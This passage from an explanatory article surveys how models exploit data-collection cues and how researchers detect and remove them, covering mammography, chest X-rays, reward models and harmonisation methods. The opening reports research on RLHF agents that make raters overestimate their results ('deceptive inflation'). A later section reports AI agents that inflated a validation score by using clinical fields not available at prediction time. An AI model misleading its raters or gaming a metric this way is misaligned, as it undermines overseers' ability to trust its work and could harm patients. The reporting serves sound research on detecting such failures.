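Here E is the average over what the rater thinks may have happened, and β measures how consistently the rater picks the option that seems better. If each course of events always shows the rater the same thing, standard RLHF with unlimited data favours whatever looks best to the rater.

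Lang and colleagues prove that when this leads to behaviour that isn't truly best, the agent must differ in at least one of two ways from an agent that behaves optimally but doesn't look optimal to the rater. In deceptive inflation, it causes raters to overestimate its results more, as in the hidden error. In overjustification, it does worse work to avoid being underestimated. Their example of overjustification is a student who spends a whole weekly meeting proving how much work they did, which leaves no time to plan the next steps.

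A developer who knew exactly what raters believed could sometimes correct for this. If two outcomes always look identical to raters, the developer can infer from their choices only the average value they expect, and many combinations of values would give the same average. In four simulated cases with artificial raters, standard RLHF failed every time, while taking the raters' beliefs into account led to the best behaviour in three. Lang and colleagues attribute one of those three successes to luck, because the choices didn't contain enough information to identify the right values. With real raters, a developer would also have to estimate what each person believed about events they couldn't see.

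### When there is no fact to get wrong

For some questions, the raters' view is what a reward model should learn. When people choose between two birthday poems or two levels of formality, there is no correct answer independent of their preferences, so a model that predicts those preferences perfectly has made no error. It may still predict other people's preferences poorly.

When tastes differ, an AI judge can be trained to predict the share of people who prefer each answer. *Judging with Confidence* (2025) describes a way to do this. The training uses a standard penalty for wrong predictions, so if 70% of raters prefer answer A, the judge does best by predicting 70%. On a factual question, a judge trained this way would accurately predict how many people believe a falsehood.

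Many ratings combine taste and fact. Bhattacharjee and colleagues distinguish factual claims that someone can check from claims based on values or faith and claims about personal experience, but one answer can contain several kinds of claim. A rater who prefers one travel plan because it seems cheaper is expressing both a taste for low prices and a belief about what the trip costs. The rater could be wrong about the cost, though not about the taste, and the recorded choice doesn't show whether they made that mistake.

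## How can reliance on collection cues be detected?

A developer who suspects a collection cue needs to know whether the data contain it and whether the model uses it. Testing the data takes less work and can often be done before training, but only testing the model can show that it relies on the cue.

### Predicting the label from collection information

The easiest test is a process-only baseline, a classifier that predicts the label using only information about the collection process, such as the scanner, hospital or file size. If the collection process is unrelated to the label, the AUC on new examples should be about 0.5. It was 0.75 in the two-scanner example, and 0.89 using hospital variables alone in the New York hip-fracture study.

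A high score shows that the information would help a model that had it, but not that an image reveals the information or that a network would learn to extract it. A low score is weak reassurance, because the classifier can use only what somebody recorded and thought to include.

### Image size and serial numbers in mammograms

Toufah and colleagues ran tests of this kind on six public collections of mammograms (breast X-rays). They gave a standard, untuned classifier information that should be unrelated to cancer. One test used only the image's dimensions. Another used four measures of sharpness and contrast, which they calculated after resizing every image to the same dimensions. Before testing the Chinese collection CMMD, they committed in writing to investigate any AUC above 0.60 before training a cancer model.

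| Collection | Information given to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| KAU-BCMD, local copy | Image size | 1.0000 |
| KAU-BCMD, Kaggle copy | Image size | 0.979 |
| KAU-BCMD, Kaggle copy, resized | Sharpness and contrast | 0.847 |
| CMMD, both parts | Image size | 0.500 |
| CMMD, both parts | Sharpness and contrast | 0.628 |
| CMMD, both parts | Which part the patient is in | 0.775 |
| CMMD, first part only | Sharpness and contrast | 0.581 |
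| CMMD, first part only | Patient's serial number | 0.9926 |
| CBIS-DDSM | Image size | 0.654 |
| VinDr-Mammo, incomplete copy | Image size | 0.573 |
| INbreast | Image size | 0.486 |

KAU-BCMD comes from a Saudi university, and its labels are radiologists' ratings. In both copies, no image rated suspicious had the same dimensions as any image rated normal. The score on the copy from Kaggle, a website for sharing datasets, fell short of 1 because of a single patient, whose four suspicious images were 1,282 pixels wide. Whenever this patient was in the test data, the training data had no images of that width. The classifier grouped the four images with normal ones that were 1,284 pixels wide, which were closer in width than the nearest suspicious images, at 1,267 pixels. Exporting or cropping the two classes differently would produce this pattern, though the researchers didn't see how the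 files were made.

Resizing the images to one fixed size, as is usual for neural networks, removed the difference in dimensions, but sharpness and contrast still gave an AUC of 0.847. Toufah and colleagues suggest that resizing can't give the two groups of files the same history of compression and lost detail, but they haven't tested this.

All the images in CMMD have the same dimensions, so image size could not predict anything. Sharpness and contrast exceeded the limit, so the researchers looked at how the collection was organised. About 51% of the breasts in the first of its two parts had cancer, compared with 98% in the second. The researchers dropped the second part, repeated the planned tests on the first, and got two passes.

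They later tried the serial number in each patient's identifier, which predicted cancer almost perfectly. The records were in long runs of the same diagnosis. No breast had cancer between 40% and 70% of the way through the numbering, and every breast did between 80% and 90%.

A model that sees only pixels can't read a serial number, so 0.9926 doesn't show how well an image model could do by using collection cues. The order would matter to such a model if something visible, such as a scanner setting, had changed along with the numbers, but the researchers didn't check this. The result does show that the two passes had established little, because the data were the same before and after the researchers thought of the serial number. They caution that a pass doesn't guarantee that the data are free of such cues.

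A failing result also needs interpretation. CBIS-DDSM exceeded the limit on the average of 20 random splits, but each of its two parts stayed below the limit on the official split. Toufah and colleagues acknowledge that they chose the average after seeing the results. The CBIS-DDSM images are scans of film cropped to the breast, so their size may partly reflect breast size. VinDr-Mammo passed, but would have failed with a limit of 0.55. In CMMD, age alone predicted cancer with an AUC of 0.68. The researchers reported this but did not count it as a fault, because older patients in such a group really are more likely to have cancer. They did not measure how much a cancer model would gain from any of these cues.

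The case for running the tests anyway is that they cost so little. Reading the dimensions of about 10,000 files took four minutes. (All three researchers work for a company that develops mammography software, and two are named on a patent application for checks on input data.)

### Removing the subject from the input

Another test removes the subject from the input, for example by hiding the lungs in an X-ray, and trains a classifier on what is left. If the rest of the input contains no cue, the classifier should do no better than guessing. In the best-known failure of this test, classifiers trained on SNLI hypotheses without the premises did better than guessing. Unlike the process-only baseline, this test doesn't require anyone to record the cue, or even know about it.

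As with the hidden lungs, this shows only that a cue is available. Testing whether a model uses the cue requires hiding the subject after the model has been trained.

The test misses cues that are hidden along with the subject, such as surgical ink on a mole. It can also raise false alarms, because a disease may affect the rest of the picture, and the outline of the hidden area may reveal the shape of a diseased organ. A model that wasn't trained on X-rays with black patches may also behave strangely just because the patch is unfamiliar.

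### Predicting the collector from the input

A developer can also train a classifier to predict the scanner, hospital or annotator from the input. If the input contains no information about the collector, the classifier should do no better than chance. It usually does much better, as the studies of X-rays, tissue samples and photographs found.

Recovering a cue from a model's embeddings shows that the information is available, but the model's predictions may ignore it. Suppose a network summarises each X-ray in two numbers, one that tracks a shadow on the lung and one that tracks the scanner. If the network's last step multiplies the scanner's number by zero, a researcher could still identify the scanner perfectly from the summary, but changing the scanner would never change the diagnosis. *SHORTKIT-ML*, a framework for finding shortcuts in medical images, notes that simple classifiers can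 often recover patients' sensitive attributes from a model's embeddings.

*Detecting shortcut learning for fair medical AI using shortcut testing* (Brown, Tomasev and colleagues, 2023) introduced a way to test whether such information affects predictions. The study looked at patients' age, which isn't a collection cue, but a developer could apply the same procedure to the scanner. The researchers trained networks to detect fluid around the lungs and predict age at the same time. During training, they either encouraged or discouraged the network from representing age, at 25 different strengths with five runs each. The resulting 125 models varied in how much information about age they contained.

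They then checked whether models that contained more of it also had larger differences between age groups in missed cases and false alarms. In the original data, the link was weak but statistically significant, with a rank correlation of magnitude 0.22. When they removed some patients so that those with fluid were on average 11 years older than those without, the magnitude rose to 0.67. When they instead balanced the ages, they found no significant link.

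The best evidence that a model can encode information without relying on it comes from models that could predict age about equally well, with an average error of 8.5 to 9.5 years. Their performance differed by an average of 1.6% per decade of age when they were trained on the balanced data, and by 47% when they were trained on the data with the age gap. Measuring only how well the models encoded age would not have revealed this difference.

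Shortcut testing requires many training runs and a record of the suspected attribute, and its result can depend on a narrow statistical margin. Brown and colleagues concluded that an acne classifier's poor performance on older patients did not come from a shortcut, because the correlation of 0.18 was not significant (p = 0.07). They did count a slightly higher correlation, 0.22, as a shortcut in the chest X-rays.

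They also define a shortcut more narrowly than most researchers, counting only effects that make a model less fair without considerably improving its performance. A collection cue usually improves performance on data from the same source. Anyone using this method to look for such a cue should therefore measure performance on data where the cue no longer predicts the label.

### Why heat maps often miss these cues

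A heat map colours the parts of an image that contributed most to a prediction. Heat maps exposed the copyright tag on horse pictures because the tag was in a corner, away from the horse, and anyone could recognise it. Many collection cues have no separate location. If an emergency scanner produces images with more contrast, the lungs have more contrast too, so a model that relies on contrast can produce a map that highlights the lungs. A doctor would probably find that map reassuring, but it doesn't show whether the model used a shadow in the lungs or the contrast typical of that scanner.

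A person also has to notice that something on the map is wrong, which is hard without knowing what to look for. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022) raises this problem in its title. Heat maps are more useful for suggesting possible cues, which a developer can then test by editing the image, as the researchers did when they pasted the tag onto a Ferrari.

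### Matched test sets

A matched test set contains examples chosen so that the collection process no longer predicts the label. The developer tests the model on it without retraining. If the model doesn't depend on collection cues, its AUC should stay about the same.

In the hospital with two scanners, matching would mean testing on groups of diseased and healthy patients in which the same share had used the emergency scanner. The full model's AUC would fall from 0.89 to 0.80, as it did at the hospital with a single scanner, while a model using only the shadow would stay at 0.80. For the hip-fracture model, matching removed almost all the apparent skill.

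Matching works only for recorded variables. It also shrinks the test set, since many patients have no good match, and this makes the AUC less certain. AUC can also drop after matching even if the model did not rely on a cue. If researchers match on a symptom such as pain, the patients without the disease may have other conditions that look similar in an image, which makes the task harder.

### Holding out collectors

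A collector-disjoint split tests a model only on data from collectors absent from its training set. Accuracy should be about the same as on a random split of the same size.

Holding out one collector at a time can give misleading results, because some collectors' examples are easier than others'. Geva and colleagues did this with the five most productive writers of OpenBookQA, the science quiz. The change in accuracy ranged from a drop of 13.5 points to a rise of 8.2, and accuracy hardly changed for the person who had written 24% of the questions. A rise doesn't mean the model had learned nothing specific to the other writers, since the held-out writer's questions may have been easy. For this reason, the researchers also tried moving some of a held-out writer's questions into the training data.

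An average over many collectors can also hide a bad result. In records from 12 Chinese hospitals, Bao and colleagues report an AUC of 0.925 for all patients together but 0.866 at the worst hospital. Splitting the data by collector cannot reveal a habit that all the collectors share, as the writers of MultiNLI did.

### Stopping the record at the first sign of suspicion

For medical records, the developer can use only the data recorded before staff first act on a suspicion, as in the sepsis studies. Some drop in AUC is normal, but if a model doesn't depend on suspicion, its AUC should drop no more than that of a similar model that never had access to the orders.

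The earlier record can still contain some signs of suspicion. Patients whom nobody ever suspected of being ill have no moment when suspicion began, so researchers have to choose a cut-off for them. If that leaves them with longer records than the patients who were ill, the difference in length can affect the comparison.

### Editing one cue at a time

Counterfactual pairs, which are pairs of inputs that differ only in the cue, give the most direct evidence that a model uses it. If the model doesn't use the cue, its outputs for both inputs should be the same. The photographs of moles with and without ink are a good example because the researchers marked the skin instead of editing the images.

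Developers have to suspect a cue before they can test it by editing the input, and an edit can change more than intended. Testing one cue at a time can also miss two cues that each produce the same prediction on their own. If a horse picture has both a copyright tag and a distinctive border, removing the tag may not change the model's prediction because the border is enough.

### AI agents that build clinical models

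These checks matter more as AI agents begin to choose the inputs of clinical models. In the study by Bao and colleagues, the two AI agents that picked unavailable fields had been told to maximise the AUC. A much simpler program, which had no language model and repeatedly added whichever field most improved the score on validation data, also picked unavailable fields. The leaking fields help predict death, and the score doesn't penalise their use. Rewarding average precision instead of AUC made no difference.

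This is also hard to detect from the AUC. In records of 430,731 hospital admissions, the leaking fields raised average precision by 0.38 but AUC by only 0.07.

The researchers compared two ways to detect the leak. A filter for suspicious column names caught it in all ten runs with the original names, but in none after the researchers renamed the columns, for example by calling the length of stay a "severity index". Tracing each column to its source and time of recording caught the leak in all ten runs under either set of names. This second method treats a combined column as available only if all its inputs were available, and rejects any column without a stated source. It would still accept a column whose stated source is false.

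An instruction to predict at admission stopped those two agents from leaking. But in August 2026, an older DeepSeek model had failed to follow it in nine of ten runs and GPT-4o in four of ten, though the full logs of those runs are missing. An agent based on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 didn't leak with or without the instruction, but that result comes from a small check in a chat window.

Most of these experiments used artificial patient records, and no independent clinicians have confirmed the researchers' list of leaking fields. The experiments also concern only timing, but an agent would have the same reason to use a scanner's identity whenever that raised the validation score.

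### Testing a reward model

For reward models, the most useful process-only baseline predicts the rater's choice from which models wrote the two answers. *IsoVRBench* (2026) applies this baseline to reward models for AI-generated video. On existing test sets of human video comparisons, a baseline given only the names of the two video generators predicted 74.1% to 78.2% of the choices. It was more accurate on every test set than VideoReward, a reward model that had access to the videos. In one test set, the weakest generator won 16.8% of its comparisons and the strongest won 80.9%.

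A reward model can therefore score well on these tests by recognising which generator made each video. Its accuracy is hard to interpret unless the developer also reports how accurately the generator's identity alone predicts people's choices. Those choices may still be sound, because some generators make better videos.

Yang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance*, tested whether models follow this cue. They studied a dataset in which people watched a video and chose the more accurate of two AI-written descriptions of someone's emotions. Seven AI systems wrote the descriptions, and a simple word-based classifier could identify which system wrote a description 99.5% of the time. The researchers then separated the 552 pairs in which the person had chosen the description from the system that usually lost. The table gives weighted F1 scores, where random guessing scores about 50.

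| What predicted the choice | All 1,625 pairs | Pairs won by the usual loser |
|---|---|---|
| Length and system identity only | 65.8 | 9.8 |
| Trained model, descriptions only | 66.5 | 20.4 |
| Trained model, descriptions, video frames and sound | 66.8 | 27.5 |
| Similar model without training on these choices | 64.3 | 36.5 |

Removing the video hardly changed the overall score, even though checking a description of a video requires watching it. When people chose the usual loser, the trained models mostly picked the usual winner.

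But the right-hand column may exaggerate the problem, because only one person judged each of these pairs, and selecting the surprising choices also selects the mistakes. Suppose the usual winner had written the better description in 90% of pairs, and people chose correctly 70% of the time. They would then choose the usual winner in 66% of pairs, as they did in this dataset, and a perfect judge would agree with only about a fifth of their surprising choices. Having several people judge those pairs again would show how many of the choices were mistakes. Yang, Ma and colleagues recommend using several raters in future versions of the dataset.

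A developer can test for reliance on collection cues by having the reward model score answers without their prompts. If two answers differ only in which question they address, the model should not consistently score one higher. In other cases a preference may be justified, since a false or rude answer is usually bad whatever the question was. *Poolwise* (Modrzejewski and Radzikowski, 2026) uses a more varied test, scoring each answer with its own prompt, paraphrases of that prompt, a generic instruction and the wrong prompt.

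To find out whether a prompt affects the model's choice of answer, the developer should check how often removing the prompt changes the highest-scoring answer. Changes in the raw scores can be misleading, because removing a prompt might lower every score by two points without changing which answer scores highest.

Holding out raters is easy if the dataset identifies them, and Verhoeven and colleagues did so when they measured counterfactual memorisation. A developer could hold out a whole recruitment wave in the same way, but a drop in accuracy would be ambiguous if the waves contained different kinds of people. Holding out all the answers from one language model would also help to show whether the reward model can judge a style that was absent from its training comparisons.

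Finally, the developer can edit one feature of an answer at a time and measure how the reward model's score changes, as researchers have done with lists, bold text and jargon. The developer should report the size of the change, because one version can win every comparison by a tiny margin. Asking people to judge the same pairs, as Bharadwaj and colleagues did, helps distinguish a flaw in the reward model from a preference that people share.

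### Searching for cues that nobody suspects

Most of these tests require someone to first suspect a particular cue. Language models can now generate candidates, but many of these are accidental or harmless patterns, so checking them matters more than generating them.

In *UNMASK*, a language model reads training examples without their labels and writes each suspected pattern as a short piece of code that returns true or false, such as whether a sentence contains "never". The researchers run the code on the data and keep patterns that predict a label in one part of the data and again in a separate part. They then check whether the classifier too often predicts the label a pattern suggests on examples that contain the pattern but have a different label. For each remaining pattern, a language model removes the pattern from the text without changing the text's meaning, and another checks the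 edit. A pattern counts as a cue that the classifier uses only if removing it makes the classifier less likely to predict the suggested label.

A strong pattern in the data does not prove that a model relies on it. On MultiNLI, ten patterns passed the checks on the data, including negation and words shared between the two sentences. BERT used nine of them, and RoBERTa, a later model with a similar design, used six. One pattern, with "always" or "every" in the premise and "never" or "no" in the hypothesis, made the odds of its label ten times as high, but neither model used it.

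The researchers also tried the method on film reviews, where words such as "terrible" predict a negative label because they express the reviewer's opinion. The method correctly identified none of the 13 patterns they could test as a cue. In a manual check of 100 edits to the sentence pairs, 94 had kept the correct label.

The method can't find cues that are hard to write as a short rule, such as a writer's general style. It also often removes several patterns in one edit, so the measured effect of each is an upper limit. On RewardBench 2, the researchers checked only the data, not any reward model. In the safety part, apologetic refusals almost always won, but this may not be a fault, because refusing is often the right answer to a dangerous request.

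*Automatically Finding Reward Model Biases* (Wang, Arcuschin and Conmy, 2026) starts from the reward model's scores instead. A language model reads answers with their scores and suggests features that the high-scoring answers share. Other language models rewrite answers to add or remove each feature. A feature counts as a bias if adding it raises the average score but makes a separate judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, less likely to prefer the answer. The program keeps the most promising features, creates variations of them and repeats the process.

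To remove false findings, Wang and colleagues tested the remaining features on new prompts, used rewriting models from three companies, and applied a strict correction for the number of features tested. They also read through those that were left by hand. This left 17 features, 10 of which passed a final test on previously unused prompts.

The reward model Skywork-V2-8B often preferred answers with three spaces between words. The search passed through spelling errors, repeated words and extra spaces before reaching this feature. When prompts asked about events that had never happened, adding invented details to an answer raised its score by 2.5 points on average, which corresponds to a 93% chance of winning under the Bradley–Terry model. The judge preferred the answer with those details only 16% of the time.

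Wang and colleagues also planted artificial preferences in a reward model to test whether the first step of the search would suggest them. That step was most reliable when a moderate share of the answers had the preferred feature, and it can't suggest a feature that appears in none of them. The later variations may help with rare features. However, the method only finds a bias when the judge and the reward model disagree, so it misses any bias they share. *RewardExplainer* (2026) partly avoids this problem by starting from pairs where the reward model disagrees with a person's choice. It then keeps an explanation only if edits in both directions change the scores as predicted.

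A bias that such a search finds need not come from the collection process. Nobody has shown that raters preferred answers with triple spaces, and the reward model may behave oddly on text unlike anything in its training data. To trace the bias to the ratings, a researcher would have to find the pattern in the preference pairs, remove it, and retrain the reward model.

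## How can collection cues be removed from data and classifiers?

The most reliable way to avoid a collection cue is to gather data so that the collection process doesn't predict the label. Most developers use data that someone else gathered, though, so they have to correct the dataset or change how the model learns from it. These repairs can work well, but they all need either some examples that break the link between process and label or an assumption to replace them.

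### Designing the collection

Laboratory scientists have long dealt with this problem. As *Covariate balanced allocation of samples to batches* explains, they often have to process samples in batches because equipment, reagents and staff are limited, and each batch can affect the measurements differently. *Experimental design for single-cell RNA sequencing* traces the standard precautions to the statistician R. A. Fisher, who set out the principles of replication, randomisation and blocking in 1935. Blocking here means spreading every group evenly across the batches.

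*Randomization in Laboratory Procedure Is Key to Obtaining Reproducible Microarray Results* describes what can happen when samples aren't randomized during processing. Four laboratories measured gene activity in the same RNA samples, in five runs. Some runs handled male and female samples separately at one step, and others grouped the samples by strain. Many more genes seemed to differ by sex in the runs that separated the sexes, and many more seemed to differ by strain in the runs that grouped by strain. The extra genes can't be due to biology, since every run used the same samples.

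Although a hospital can't decide at random who gets an emergency scan, it can choose at random between two equivalent machines or scan some healthy volunteers on the emergency machine. Photographs are easier to control. ObjectNet, for example, randomized the rooms and camera angles. When people write examples, each writer should produce some for every label. The workers who wrote SNLI and MultiNLI did this, but it couldn't remove the habits they all shared.

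Annotators should work without collection details that might sway them, such as which department ordered a scan. But a radiologist who knows why a doctor ordered the scan may read it more accurately, so a dataset could include both a blinded reading and the ordinary report to let researchers see where the two differ. The collectors should also record the scanner, its settings, the site, the date, the annotator and any processing of the file, because many remedies depend on this information and it is hard to reconstruct later.

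### Reweighting the images

If a dataset already contains a cue, a developer can make some examples count for more than others during training. The weight for each combination of label and process is

weight = P(label) × P(process) / P(label, process)

The top of the fraction is how common the combination would be if label and process were unrelated, and the bottom is how common it actually is. In the two-scanner example, 20% of the images show disease and 40% come from the emergency scanner, so diseased emergency images would make up 8% of the data if disease and scanner were unrelated. They actually make up 16%, so each gets a weight of 0.5.

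| Images | Number | Weight | Weighted number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diseased, emergency | 160 | 0.5 | 80 |
| Diseased, outpatient | 40 | 3 | 120 |
| Healthy, emergency | 240 | 1.33 | 320 |
| Healthy, outpatient | 560 | 0.86 | 480 |

After weighting, the disease rate is 20% on both scanners, so the scanner no longer predicts disease. The best model for the weighted data therefore uses only the shadow, and its AUC is 0.80 instead of 0.89.

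The drawback is that a few images now have a large influence. The 40 diseased outpatient images carry 60% of the weight for disease, so a labelling error in one of them has six times the effect of an error in a diseased emergency image. The 200 diseased images are now equivalent to only about 100 equally weighted ones, by a standard formula for effective sample size.

Resampling, which means drawing images at random in proportion to their weights, has much the same effect. A developer could also discard images until disease is equally common on both scanners, but would lose 500 of the healthy outpatient images or 143 of the diseased emergency ones. Filtering out every image that the cue classifies correctly is riskier, because it would leave only 40 diseased outpatient images and 240 healthy emergency ones. The scanner would then predict the label perfectly, with disease now linked to the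 outpatient scanner instead of the emergency one.

Weighting training images also tends to work less well in very large networks, which can memorise the rare images instead of learning what they share with the rest. *An Investigation of Why Overparameterization Exacerbates Spurious Correlations* (2020) examines this problem.

### When weighting isn't enough

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-distribution Generalization in the Presence of Nuisance-Induced Spurious Correlations*, derive the same weight and show why it can fail even with unlimited data. Suppose disease makes an image one unit brighter, and the emergency scanner makes it two units brighter. Weighting removes the link between scanner and disease, but brightness still depends on both. Brighter images in the weighted data show disease more often, so a model may learn to use brightness. This would mislead the model at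 a hospital that sends only healthy patients to the brighter scanner, because the brightest images there come from healthy patients.

One remedy adds a penalty to weighted training. The model has to learn a summary of the image that predicts the label well, but the summary and label together must give no information about how the image was collected.

In a test with chest X-rays, 90% of the pneumonia images in the training data came from one collection and 90% of the healthy images came from another. The test data reversed these proportions. Ordinary training got 37% of the test images right, where guessing would get 50%, and weighting with the penalty got 61%. On images like those in the training data, that method was 75% accurate, compared with 89% for ordinary training.

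The researchers gave the method a four-pixel border around each image instead of the name of the collection. They reasoned that the border reflects the equipment but contains no signs of pneumonia. This is useful when nobody recorded the scanner, but only if the border really shows no disease. The images were just 32 pixels wide, which probably lowered every score.

### Harmonising measurements

Harmonisation changes the measurements themselves, so that data from different sites look as if they came from one. A common method, ComBat, began in genetics and is now popular in brain imaging. *Empirical assessment of the assumptions of ComBat with diffusion tensor imaging* writes out its model, which for one measurement, such as the volume of a brain region, is

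measurement = α + Xβ + γ + δε

Here α is the overall average, and Xβ is the effect of traits the researcher wants to keep, such as age. The site adds a constant γ and multiplies the remaining variation ε by δ. ComBat estimates γ and δ for each site, then subtracts γ and divides the remaining variation by δ. It pools information across many measurements to make these estimates steadier when a site has few samples.

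Buhule, Minster and colleagues (2014), in *Stratified randomization controls better for batch effects in 450K methylation analysis*, describe how removing batch effects went wrong in their own study. They compared chemical marks on the DNA of 46 obese and 46 lean Samoan men, using chips that each hold 12 samples, and had put the two groups' samples on separate chips. Harmonising the data with ComBat increased the number of DNA sites that differed between the groups from 25,650 to 94,191, out of about 470,000.

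ComBat had seemed to work by the usual check, since repeated measurements of the same sample now agreed more closely. A conference accepted the results. But the researchers were uneasy about the number of findings, so they repeated the study with 92 other men from the same population and balanced body size, age and region across the chips. This time no sites differed, with or without ComBat.

The second study doesn't prove that obesity leaves no such marks, since 92 men may be too few to detect small differences. The men in it were also slightly younger, and its obese group was less heavy, but these differences in age and weight are much too small to explain a drop from 94,191 findings to none.

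Images are harder to harmonise than single measurements. Resizing them to the same dimensions can leave differences in texture, as it did in the Saudi mammograms. Another approach is to generate images of combinations missing from the data. *Generating Chest X-Ray Counterfactuals by Specialising Foundation Image Models* (2026) describes a dataset in which the direction of the X-ray beam predicted fluid around the lungs. When the researchers added artificial versions of the X-rays to the training data, the classifier relied less on this cue and detected fluid just as well. They checked this with images from a different generator, so the classifier couldn't do well just by recognising the first generator's style.

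### Training a model to hide the collector

Adversarial training adds a second classifier, the adversary, which tries to name the collector from the main model's internal representation of the input. The main model learns to predict the label while making the adversary fail. It minimises

loss on the label − λ × the adversary's loss on the collector

where λ sets how much hiding the collector matters.

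*Deep learning-based unlearning of dataset bias for MRI harmonisation and confound removal* (Dinsdale, Jenkinson and Namburete, 2021) describes a version of adversarial training that repeats three steps. First, the network is trained on its main task, in this case estimating a person's age from a brain scan. Next, the adversary is trained to identify the scanner from the network's representation, which is held fixed. Finally, the representation is adjusted so that the adversary gives every scanner the same probability. This is done by minimising the average of −(1/N) Σ log pₖ, where N is the number of scanners and pₖ is the probability the adversary gives to scanner k.

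A classifier could identify which of three scanners had been used from an ordinary network's representation 96% of the time, but only 34% of the time after adversarial training, close to the 33% expected from guessing. The average error in predicted age rose from 3.24 to 3.38 years on the largest dataset, but fell from 4.19 to 3.90 and from 2.89 to 2.56 on the other two. Nearly all of the improvement on the smaller datasets also appeared when the researchers gave the three datasets equal influence without hiding the scanner information. The adversary's failure also doesn't quite prove that the scanner information is gone, because a different classifier might still find it.

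Other methods replace the adversary with a direct measure of dependence. The network splits its representation into one part for the label and another for the collector, and minimises

loss on both predictions + λ × dependence between the two parts

Distance correlation, for example, measures whether pairs of images that are far apart in one part also tend to be far apart in the other. It is zero only if the two parts are independent.

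### Training for the worst group or for every site

Worst-group training, or group DRO (short for "distributionally robust optimisation"), divides the examples by label and collector. *Understanding-informed Bias Mitigation for Fair CMR Segmentation* (2025) gives the quantity that training minimises:

the largest, over all groups g, of (1/n_g) × Σ loss

where n_g is the number of examples in group g and the sum runs over those examples. In the two-scanner example, the model that uses both shadow and scanner does worst on diseased outpatients, with a mean squared error of 0.60. A model that uses the shadow alone does worst on diseased patients in general, with an error of 0.35, so this method would prefer it. But the method would then keep raising everyone's predicted risk to reduce that error further, and the outputs would no longer be accurate probabilities.

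Invariance methods look for a rule that works equally well at every site. *When Does Group Invariant Learning Survive Spurious Correlations?* (2022) states the objective as

Σ weighted loss at each site + λ × penalty for differences between sites

The weights make each label equally common at every site, and the penalty can be, for example, the variance of the loss across sites. These methods need several sites where the cue predicts the label to different degrees, since a cue that works the same way at all of them looks like a real sign of disease. Puli and colleagues point out that if the sites' images look different enough, the model can recognise the site and apply a separate rule to each, which satisfies the penalty without removing the cue.

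### Letting a biased model absorb the cue

Developers can also train a deliberately biased model on the cue alone and combine it with the main model. In a product of experts, they multiply the two models' outputs during training, so the main model gains little from learning what the biased model already supplies. They then discard the biased model.

The two-scanner example shows why this can work. A scanner-only model puts the odds of disease at 160 to 240 (0.67) for emergency images and 40 to 560 (0.07) for outpatient images. To reach the correct combined odds, the main model has to multiply those odds by 7 when there is a shadow and by one third when there isn't. These factors are the likelihood ratios from Bayes' rule, and they are the same on both scanners. At a new hospital, developers can multiply the local odds of disease by the same ratios.

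*Nuisances via Negativa* (2022) describes another version, which weights each example by (1 − p)^γ, where p is the biased model's probability for the correct label and γ is a positive number. Examples that the biased model can confidently label correctly from the cue then count for little. Researchers have often used such methods on text. According to *MiMu* (2025), after ordinary training the language model BERT scored 84.2% on MultiNLI but 61.5% on HANS, a test set designed so that shortcuts such as counting shared words fail.

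A related approach corrects a model's predictions after training. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) examined a network that used chest drains to recognise collapsed lungs. Its AUC was 0.23 on a test set where drains no longer went with the disease. Correcting its outputs for how common collapsed lungs were among patients with and without drains raised the study's summary score from 0.37 to 0.73. Retraining the network's last layer raised it to 0.56, or 0.62 with the same correction. The network must therefore have also learned real signs of a collapsed lung, and much of its error came from the wrong prior odds.

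### Borrowing features from another diagnosis

In *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020) tested whether a network for diagnosing heart failure could learn what to look for by training on a different disease. They studied 1,296 patients with acute respiratory failure. In one experiment, they chose the training patients so that everyone with heart failure was at least 63 and everyone without it was younger, but age and heart failure were unrelated in the test set.

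They started with a network trained on two large public collections of chest X-rays, then trained it to recognise pneumonia in patients whose age didn't predict that disease. Next they froze everything except the last layer, which has about a thousand adjustable numbers, and trained that layer on the skewed heart failure data. The AUC was 0.84 (95% confidence interval 0.73 to 0.92), compared with 0.66 (0.54 to 0.77) when they trained all the layers on the skewed data in the usual way. The intervals are wide because the test set had only 111 patients.

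The researchers ran a similar test with a collection cue instead of age. They smoothed the X-rays with one of two filters, depending on the diagnosis, to imitate hospitals that process images differently. Borrowing features from pneumonia again beat ordinary training, whether the difference between filters was easy or hard to detect. When it was hard to detect, the AUC was 0.82, the same as for a network trained on data without the cue.

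The method depends on the other diagnosis being free of the same cue. When the researchers also linked the filter to pneumonia, a weak link did little harm, but a strong one reduced performance nearly to that of ordinary training if the filter was at least moderately easy to detect. The two diseases must also share useful features.

### How do the methods compare with ordinary training?

Müller and Berens (2026), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging*, compared several of these methods under the same conditions. In one task, networks were trained to detect fluid around the lungs, and the cue was the patient's sex. In the other, they were trained to detect drusen, small deposits in the eye, and the cue was an artificial filter that imitated equipment noise. The cue matched the label in 95% of the training images. The table gives AUCs. "Reversed" means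 the cue pointed to the wrong label in 95% of the test images.

| Training method | Lungs, original test set | Lungs, reversed | Eyes, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.79 | 0.46 | 0.74 |
| Resampling | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.90 |
| Adversary | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.93 |
| Distance correlation | 0.79 | 0.49 | 0.88 |
| Distance correlation and resampling | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.98 |
| Mutual information penalty | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

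Plain resampling was the simplest method in the table and did almost as well as any other on the lung images. The penalty on mutual information, another measure of dependence, worked well without resampling but took 52 minutes to train on the lung images, compared with 3 minutes for distance correlation with resampling. The methods tended to help less when the cue was a weaker predictor. The adversary was an exception on the lung images, where it helped with weaker cues but did worse once the cue became very strong. The researchers knew the cue in advance and studied only one at a time. In practice, a network that loses one cue may switch to another.

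Adversarial training can help least when confounding is strongest. *Robust Mitigation of Age-Dependent Confounding Effects via Sample-Difficulty Decorrelation* (2026) measured how much networks' performance on chest X-rays depended on the patient's age. With adversarial training, this dependence was 21.7% with no added age shift and 32.2% with the strongest shift, about the same as the 32.3% average for ordinary training.

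Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, tested methods on small datasets with very strong cues, which is closer to what many hospitals have. Methods that use explanations of the model's decisions generally did better than worst-group training and last-layer retraining. The most consistent one, which Bender had helped develop, added edited images to the training data. Many of the methods needed to know which group each image belonged to, and the software for guessing the groups worked poorly when one was very small. So few images broke the pattern that the researchers also couldn't reliably choose settings such as λ. They note that in some earlier benchmarks, ordinary training did at least as well as the special methods.

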